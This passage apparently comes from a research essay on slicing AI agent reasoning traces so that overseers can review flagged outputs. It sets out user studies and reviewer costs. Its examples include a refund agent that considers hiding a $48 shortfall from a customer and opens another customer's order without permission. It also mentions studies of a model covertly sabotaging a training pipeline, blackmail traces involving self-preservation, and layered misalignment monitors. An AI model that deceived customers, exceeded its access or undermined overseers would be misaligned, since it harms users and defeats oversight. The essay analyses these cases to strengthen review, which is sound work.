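Here line 4 set refund to zero, and line 6 would have replaced the zero with the total if the test at line 5 had gone the other way. The test therefore joins the slice, along with line 1, which supplies the number of days. The relevant slice is lines 1, 4, 5 and 8. If a programmer had typed 3 days instead of 30 in that test, the slice would now include the mistake.

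A slicer has to analyse code that didn't run to decide what another line could have changed, and it includes anything it can't rule out, which is why the slice in the gzip example grew so long. Zhang, Tallam and colleagues instead check the dependence directly by running the program again, forcing the test to go the other way, and seeing whether the later value is affected. In the refund program, forcing the test at line 5 to succeed makes line 8 print the full total, which confirms the dependence. They do these reruns only when the search for the fault requires them, so the slice can stay small.

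Both methods work only if the skipped code exists. The refund program also never checks that the goods came back, and forcing line 5 one way or the other won't reveal this, because the program has no line for that check.

A reasoning trace has no skipped code. The closest thing it has to a branch is a step where the agent decides not to do something. If the refund agent had written "No need to ask the warehouse", the overseer could change this to "I should ask the warehouse" and let the agent continue. But an agent that never considers a check usually won't mention skipping it.

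The overseer therefore needs a list of possible checks from outside the trace. One source is the set of tools the agent could have used. If it has a tool for looking up returned parcels and didn't call it, the reviewer can ask why. The shop's refund policy is another, since the reviewer can compare each of its conditions with the steps in the slice. The overseer can also run the same agent again from the start. If it looks for the parcel in 60 of 100 new runs, the lack of a check in the flagged run stands out, but this comparison is no use if the agent never looks. (*SIRCA*'s hypothetical missing actions and *FALAT*'s account of how the task should have gone serve a similar purpose.)

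Once there is a candidate, the overseer can insert the missing check just before the approval, with each of its possible results, and run the agent on from there. The results might look like this:

| Inserted before step 10 | Approvals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 96 |
| The warehouse has received the goods | 97 |
| The warehouse has not received the goods | 5 |

If the agent had checked for the parcel, its decision would have depended on what the warehouse reported. This is the closest counterpart to a potential dependence, and it suggests that telling the agent to check would solve the problem. That instruction would not be enough if the agent would have approved the refund whatever the warehouse reported.

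Unlike in a program, the list of candidate checks has no natural end. Testing twenty checks with two possible results each would take 4,000 runs at 100 runs per result. A way to start that takes fewer runs is to show a model the slice and the refund policy and ask what else must be true for the approval to follow. Asking only which earlier steps the approval uses will never find a missing premise. Liu and colleagues' strict definition of semantic support could reveal one, because it requires the premises to be sufficient. If the policy requires the goods to be back, a price and a deadline are not sufficient, and someone still has to ask the warehouse whether the goods have arrived.

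### Choosing the criterion to fit the question

Suppose the agent had written more in step 7 of the refund trace: "Credit would be $432, and the customer probably won't notice the missing $48." In step 8 the agent still drops credit because the customer wants cash. The approval doesn't depend on step 7, so even the nine-step slice, which includes control dependence, correctly leaves it out.

A reviewer who wants to know whether $480 is the right amount loses nothing. One who wants to know whether the shop should trust this agent with its customers' money has lost the most important sentence in the trace. The slice is correct for both of them, but the second reviewer needs a different starting point:

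| Question | Start from | Look for |
|---|---|---|
| Is the approval correct? | The approval | The steps that justify it |
| Was the agent allowed to do what it did? | Every action in the log | The instruction or permission behind each action |
| Why did the agent do it? | The choice between the approval and its alternatives | The steps that affect the choice, and what the agent wrote about each option |

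An agent can break a rule on the way to a correct output. Suppose the refund agent opened another customer's order while searching for the right one, and used nothing from it. No path leads from that action to the approval, so a slice from the approval omits it. If the reviewer also slices from each tool call, they can see what led the agent to make the unauthorised one. An agent that made 40 calls might then need 40 slices, though many will overlap. Ordinary software can first filter out the calls that the shop's access rules plainly allow.

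Questions about motive are harder, because the options an agent rejected can matter as much as the one it took. Anthropic judges motive when it studies transcripts of models behaving badly, including one in which Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly undermined a lab's training pipeline. A model that doesn't recognise the harm it is doing needs different safeguards from one that recognises it and goes ahead. To tell them apart, Anthropic's researchers consider what the model seemed to believe, what alternatives it had and, cautiously, what it wrote in its reasoning. They also compare similar runs and remove parts of the situation to see how the behaviour changes.

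Some of that evidence is likely to be off-path. A slice that starts from an act of sabotage should contain the steps that made the act possible, but it could easily leave out a moment when the model considered objecting openly, if no later step depended on that idea. That moment is evidence that the model knew it had another option.

However, a revealing remark isn't necessarily the reason for what the agent did. In the blackmail traces that Macar and colleagues studied, sentences about self-preservation had very little effect on the outcome. A reviewer can check a remark's effect with a forward slice, which contains the later steps that depend on it. The agent dropped the idea of credit for an unrelated reason, so the forward slice for the remark about the missing $48 contains no later steps, and the remark didn't affect this refund.

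The agent's remark about hiding the difference, which the slice leaves out, may still predict what the agent would do for someone else. To test this, the overseer could change the conversation so that the customer is happy with either cash or credit, let the agent continue 100 times from just after the remark, and count how often it offers $432 without mentioning the difference. The agent dropped the idea only because the customer prefers cash, which is more concerning than if it had written that hiding the difference would be dishonest.

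### Searching the rest of the trace

A slice can be one view among several, so these omissions would be a serious objection to slicing only if nobody looked at anything else. A person may have time to read only 39 of 156 steps, while an automatic monitor reads all of them and flags anything suspicious outside the slice.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal use of its models. It starts with probes that check a model's activations for warning signs, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. People then respond, and a slice could be part of what they receive.

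Automatic search should work well for remarks as plain as the one about the missing $48. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails* reports that current language models have largely solved the existing monitoring benchmarks, and that asking a model to read the trace is often enough for simple detection tasks. The paper proposes harder tasks, such as predicting when a model will stop reasoning, to encourage tools that do more than read the text.

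Probes are one such tool, and may help with influences that the agent didn't write down. Datta and colleagues trained a simple probe to predict, from a model's activations after each sentence, whether its current answer would be its final one. When they used the probe to stop Qwen3-4B early, it saved about 500 tokens per question, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. A similar probe could mark where in a trace the answer seems to have settled. The reviewer would then know which steps of the slice came after that point and might only explain an answer already reached.

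The main drawback of searching every step is false alarms. If the slice contains 39 of 156 steps, the search has to cover the other 117. If it wrongly marks 1% of harmless steps, each independently, about 69% of traces will contain at least one false alarm outside the slice. At a rate of 0.1%, about 11% will. Showing a forward slice next to each marked step would help a reviewer checking the answer dismiss most false alarms quickly. A reviewer looking into motive would still have to read them, because a remark can be revealing even when no later step depends on it.

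## How much reviewer effort slicing saves

A slice that removes three quarters of a trace won't necessarily save three quarters of the reviewer's time, because the reviewer still has to understand the task, judge the remaining steps and reach a verdict. A faster review is also no improvement if the reviewer misses more bad outputs. Removing a lot of text therefore doesn't guarantee that reviewers will save much time or still catch as many problems.

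### Slice sizes in programs

*An empirical study of static program slice size* (2007) covers every slice of 43 programs, the largest with 136,000 lines. With the most precise slicer, the average slice contained just under a third of the program. A third of the largest program would be about 45,000 lines, far too many to read for one bug. Slices were 50% larger when the slicer didn't track which call had led into a procedure (the calling context).

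Dynamic slices are usually much smaller. In *Locating Faults with Program Slicing*, Soremekun, Kirschner and colleagues (2021) simulated a programmer who starts where a C program fails and follows the dependences backwards to the faulty line. Across 369 bugs, the programmer had to read 40 lines on average, or 21% of the code. The best alternative, which ranked lines by how strongly they were associated with failing tests, required reading 51 lines, or 26%.

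Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone. When the simulated programmer first looked at up to five of the most suspicious lines and then switched to the slice, the average fell to 30 lines, or 15%. A trace reviewer could similarly start with a few steps that a monitor has marked and then read the slice.

These results come from favourable conditions. Most of the programs were short, and Soremekun and colleagues excluded bugs whose fix only adds code, because such bugs have no clear faulty line. The simulated programmer also recognises the faulty line on reaching it, which real programmers often fail to do. In a separate test on programs with about four faults each, ranking did better than slicing.

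### Programmers debugging with slices

In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, Parnin and Orso (2011) gave graduate students a tool that ranked lines of code from most to least suspicious. Ten participants in the main experiment clicked on the faulty line, but only one stopped using the tool at that point. The others continued for another ten minutes on average, and spent about 61% of their time after first seeing the fault.

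A shorter search didn't make people faster either. In a follow-up with ten students, Parnin and Orso moved the faulty line in one task from 83rd place to 16th. The group with the better list took 18.5 minutes and the other group 15.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. One reason is that people jumped around in the list, looking for lines that fitted their own theory of the bug, instead of reading it in order.

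The experiment shows that reading less code before reaching the fault doesn't necessarily save time, although the tool was not a slicer and lacked some of what a slice would have provided. Many participants wanted to know why a line was on the list and to trace it to its slice.

There is little evidence on slicing itself. In a 1982 study by Weiser, 21 programmers debugged short programs and later recognised slices of those programs more often than other fragments. This is evidence that programmers slice in their heads, but it doesn't show that a slicing tool would have helped them. In a later experiment by Francel and Rugaber, only four of 17 students sliced instinctively. Those four understood the program better, but they may have been better programmers to begin with.

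Parnin and Orso review five experiments in which people debugged with slices. Weiser and Lyle ran two, and Kusumoto and colleagues ran another two with six students. The fifth tested Whyline, a tool that lets a programmer click on part of a program's display and ask, for example, why a rectangle is blue.

| Experiment | Size of program | Result with slices |
|---|---|---|
| Weiser and Lyle, first | 100 lines | No improvement |
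| Weiser and Lyle, second | 25 lines | Faster on some bugs |
| Kusumoto and colleagues, first | About 400 lines | No significant difference |
| Kusumoto and colleagues, second | 25 to 52 lines | Faster on some programs |
| Whyline | 150,000 lines | Twice as fast |

In the first four experiments, slices helped only with programs short enough to read in full. The Whyline experiment is the encouraging exception. Its 20 participants worked on two real bugs in a large program, and those with the tool finished in half the time. But Whyline also answers questions and displays the run visually, so the time saved can't all be attributed to slicing.

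*Revisiting Program Slicing with Ownership-Based Information Flow* (Crichton, 2022) argues that slicing should help because people can keep only a little information about a program in mind at once. Crichton built a slicer for the programming language Rust that updates the slice as the programmer moves through the code. In a user study, slices helped programmers find relevant code, for instance by drawing attention to unexpected side effects, but sometimes left out code that a programmer needed to understand the bug. A slice contains the code that affects a value, and a reader may also need other code, such as an example of the same operation done correctly.

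Hajnal and Forgács note that even slices of a few tens of instructions can be very difficult to understand without an explanation of why each part is there. A 39-step slice of a reasoning trace is about that long.

### Selecting the evidence behind a web agent's answer

The most direct evidence on traces comes from HANSEL, a tool that Zhang and colleagues built for checking web agents. In the 96 runs they labelled, 25% of steps were evidence for the answer, but 42% of page visits included at least one such step. A tool that shows whole pages can therefore remove less of the trace than the 25% figure suggests.

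HANSEL doesn't build a dependency graph. It prompts GPT-5.4 with the task, the agent's answer and the log to select the smallest set of pages that someone would need to trace or verify the answer. It selected 227 of the 497 page visits, a reduction of 54%, with a precision of 80% and a recall of 86%. About 45 of the selected pages were unnecessary, and it missed about 29 of the 211 that were needed. The 29 missed pages could each come from a different run, so up to 30% of the selections may have been incomplete.

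Each of the 14 participants checked four answers with HANSEL and four with a display that listed the agent's sources. The table gives the averages, and the times include only trials that ended with the correct answer.

| | Source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Correct when the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| Correct when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
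| Effort, from 1 to 7 | 4.39 | 2.89 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

Participants were 22% faster with HANSEL. The difference was statistically significant, and it hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues included the trials that ended with a wrong answer.

The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Each display had only 28 trials in which the agent was wrong. If we treat these trials as independent, a 95% confidence interval for HANSEL's effect on accuracy in these trials runs from about 18 percentage points worse to 32 points better. The experiment therefore can't rule out that people miss considerably more errors when they see a selection.

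Participants rarely opened the full log when they had HANSEL. In the trials that ended correctly, they opened it 33 times in 42 trials with source links and five times in 46 trials with HANSEL. A reviewer who has a slice may not look at anything else, so keeping the full trace available may be a weak safeguard against a bad slice.

Zhang and colleagues also noticed that some participants used the selected pages as a starting point for their own check, while others mainly confirmed that the agent had taken the actions they expected. The second group accepted the agent's answer without examining whether those actions were right, so they would be likely to miss an error if the page containing it were left out of the selection.

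Participants probably saved some of the time when correcting answers rather than when judging them. In one task, the agent was supposed to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but searched in Highland Park. HANSEL reopens the page with the agent's filters and sort order in place, so a participant could just change the location. With source links, they might have had to set up the whole search again. A reviewer who only needs to reject a flagged output wouldn't save this correction time.

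### A simple model of review time

HANSEL cut the number of pages by 54% and the time by 22%. One explanation is that part of a review takes the same time however many pages there are. Dividing the page visits by the 96 runs gives an average of 5.18 pages in the full log and 2.36 in HANSEL's selection, which leads to two equations:

```
time = fixed time + (time per page × number of pages)

167.7 = fixed + per page × 5.18
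130.4 = fixed + per page × 2.36
```

The solution is about 13 seconds per page plus 99 seconds of fixed time. The fixed part is 59% of the original 168 seconds, so a tool that left no pages to read would save at most 41% of that time.

This is only an illustration, because two equations with two unknowns always have an exact fit, so the result doesn't test the model. The page counts are averages over all 96 runs, not over the eight tasks in the experiment. HANSEL also highlighted the evidence and let participants work on live pages. If those features account for half of the saving, the fixed part rises to about 80%.

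Under the model, a better extractor would save almost no reading time by cutting more pages. A perfect selection would have contained 2.20 pages per run and taken only about two seconds less to read than HANSEL's. Showing one extra page would add about 13 seconds, which seems reasonable if it makes the selection less likely to omit the page with the error.

Slicing should save a larger share of the time on long traces, because reading takes up more of the review. At ten seconds a step, a 156-step trace takes 26 minutes to read and a 39-step slice takes 6.5 minutes. If the fixed time is still 99 seconds, the slice saves 71% of the total. But a harder problem also takes longer to understand, and if the fixed time rises to ten minutes, the saving falls to 54%.

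Both figures assume that a reviewer without a slice reads every step, but many people don't. In 10 of the 42 correct trials with source links, participants went straight to a web browser and did the task themselves. Someone checking the refund could also look up the purchase date and the policy without reading the trace. When redoing the task is that easy, a slice saves effort only if checking it takes less time than redoing the task.

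### Displays that keep every step

Several tools are designed to make the trace easier to check without removing any of it. They help separate the effect of a better display from the effect of removing text.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added a checklist to the full log of a web agent. The checklist covers what the task requires and what the agent assumed, with links to the relevant steps and screenshots. In their final experiment, 12 people judged eight finished tasks each, half with the checklist and half with the ordinary log. Correctly rejecting a wrong output took them an average of 230 seconds with the checklist, 15% less than the 271 seconds it took with the ordinary log. With so few participants, the true effect on time could still be zero.

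Overall accuracy rose from 73% with the ordinary log to 77% with the checklist, but participants didn't catch more errors. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong outputs with each display. The whole improvement came from wrongly rejecting two fewer good outputs with the checklist. When participants missed an error, their confidence in the verdict rose from 3.64 out of 7 with the log to 4.82 with the checklist.

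The checklist may be partly responsible. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's own account, so it included any false claim in the log that a requirement had been met. A slice has a similar weakness because it contains the agent's claims in a shorter, tidier form.

An earlier experiment by the same team adds to this concern. Participants saw summaries of finished runs in one of three forms and judged whether the output was right. When it was wrong, they noticed 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's main actions, 52% with a short text that cited screenshots, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. People who accepted a wrong output often said they did so because the process looked reasonable. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between forms.

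The flowchart is the closest of the three to a slice, since both show a sequence of steps leading to the output. A list of requirements, unlike a slice, can include something the agent never did. For the refund, it might say "goods returned: not checked". A reviewer may do best with both, using the list to see what needs checking and the slice to see how the agent handled it.

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* reports larger gains from displays that also keep every step. The researchers randomly assigned 125 undergraduates to one of four displays, and each student judged ten solutions to grade-school maths problems. Students who saw plain text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly, compared with 85.6% for those who saw a graph linking the steps.

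However, nine of every ten solutions contained a planted error, so a student who rejected every solution would have scored 90%. The improvement in locating the exact wrong step is better evidence, because students would rarely find that step by guessing. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the graph also leads people to reject correct solutions.

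The benefit may have come from something other than the links. Students judged 80.6% of the solutions correctly with a display that showed the text step by step with colour-coded values, and 82.5% with one that presented the reasoning as lines of simple code. Neither display had a graph, and none of the differences among these two and the graph display was statistically significant. All three had a summary of the problem, consistent colours and controls for moving through the steps.

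The graph made no significant difference to speed, but the solutions had only four to seven steps, so there was little reading to save. These results suggest that a good display can help people find errors without removing anything, and a slicing tool could use the same features.

Graphs become harder to read as traces grow. Chen and colleagues tested ReasonDiag, their display of premises and suspected errors, on traces of up to about a hundred steps. Participants generally liked it, but several found the dense links confusing. One said that when many lines crossed, they couldn't see which step connected to which. A slice could help by hiding the links that don't lead to the output.

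In another case, hiding those links would have done harm. A participant was checking an answer about which New York Yankees player had the most walks in 1977. The answer rested on only a few steps, including a statistic that the model had first recalled with some doubt and later treated as established. To look for the right answer, the participant went to a list of other players that had no connection to the model's answer, and found that the model had begun to consider one of them, Roy White, but stopped without making the comparison. A slice from the final answer would have shown the doubtful statistic but not that the model had considered White.

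### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can read a long trace in seconds, so its effort is better measured in tokens than in minutes. Slicing doesn't necessarily save tokens, because a model has to read the trace to make the slice.

Take the average trace in Bogdan and colleagues' study, with 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. If one call selects the slice and the slice is a quarter of the trace, a second model reads another 1,052 tokens. The total is 5,260, or 25% more than if the second model had read the whole trace. Asking for premises one step at a time is far worse. Each call has to read everything up to that step, which adds up to about 305,000 tokens, or 72 times the length of the trace. (Reusing the computation from earlier calls would make this much cheaper.)

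Slicing saves money if a cheap model makes the slice and an expensive one reviews it, or if several reviewers use the same slice. Let s be the slice's share of the trace and k the number of reviews. Counting only the text that the models read, slicing is cheaper when

```
extractor's price per token / reviewer's price per token  <  k × (1 - s)
```

With one review and a slice a quarter the length of the trace, slicing saves money only if the extractor's price is less than 75% of the reviewer's. With four reviews, the extractor's price could be up to three times the reviewer's. The reviewer also writes its own reasoning, and the cost of that reasoning may not shrink with the slice, just as part of a person's review time is fixed.

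For a human reviewer paid $60 an hour, the 37 seconds that HANSEL saved are worth about $0.62. A slice that costs less than that to produce saves money, provided the reviewer catches as many errors as before.

A better reason to give slices to an AI reviewer is that it may judge them more accurately than full traces. TrajAudit located the decisive step more often when it hid most tool results. Models also found more errors when they checked each step against only its premises, though they raised more false alarms.

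Chen and colleagues measured a similar trade-off on long traces. ReasonDiag's automatic checker looks up factual claims on the web and uses a logic solver to test whether each step follows from its premises. It found 80% of the erroneous sentences with a precision of 31%, meaning that about two thirds of the sentences it marked were fine. GPT-5 alone, with a standard prompt, found 66% with a precision of 43%. If a person has to examine every marked sentence, the checker's extra false alarms could use up the time that a slice saves.

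### The missing experiment

None of these experiments gave reviewers slices of flagged outputs, and most of the traces were short. A useful experiment would take long traces from current models, with outputs that users or monitors had really flagged, and would randomly assign reviewers to one of three conditions:

- the full trace;
- the slice alone;
- the slice with the full trace available.

Most of the outputs in an experiment should probably be harmless, as they are when a monitor flags millions of transcripts. In the experiments so far, between half and nine tenths of the outputs were wrong, so participants had reason to keep looking. A reviewer who has cleared fifty harmless outputs may check the next one less carefully, and a short, sensible-looking slice could make that worse.

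Some of the slices should also omit the faulty step, because real extractors will sometimes do so. Let r be the share of slices that contain the faulty step, a the share of errors that reviewers catch when it is there, and b the share they catch when it isn't. Then

```
errors caught = r × a + (1 - r) × b
```

If reviewers catch 70% of errors with the full trace, r is 0.86 and b is 0.2, then a must be at least 0.78 for the slice to do as well. Slices would have to make reviewers noticeably better at spotting errors to compensate for the omitted steps. Nobody seems to have measured a and b separately.

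The value of b will depend on what else is missing from the slice. If a slice of the refund trace lacks only the miscount in step 5, the reviewer still sees both dates, the 30-day rule and the claim that the request is in time, and may well count the days and find the mistake. If the dates in step 4 are missing too, the reviewer cannot check the claim from the slice. The experiment should therefore vary which steps are missing and record whether reviewers notice the gap and open the full trace.

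It would also have to be much larger than the experiments so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 70% in the share of errors caught, researchers would need about 290 reviews of wrong outputs in each condition, or more if the same people review many of them. HANSEL's experiment had 28.
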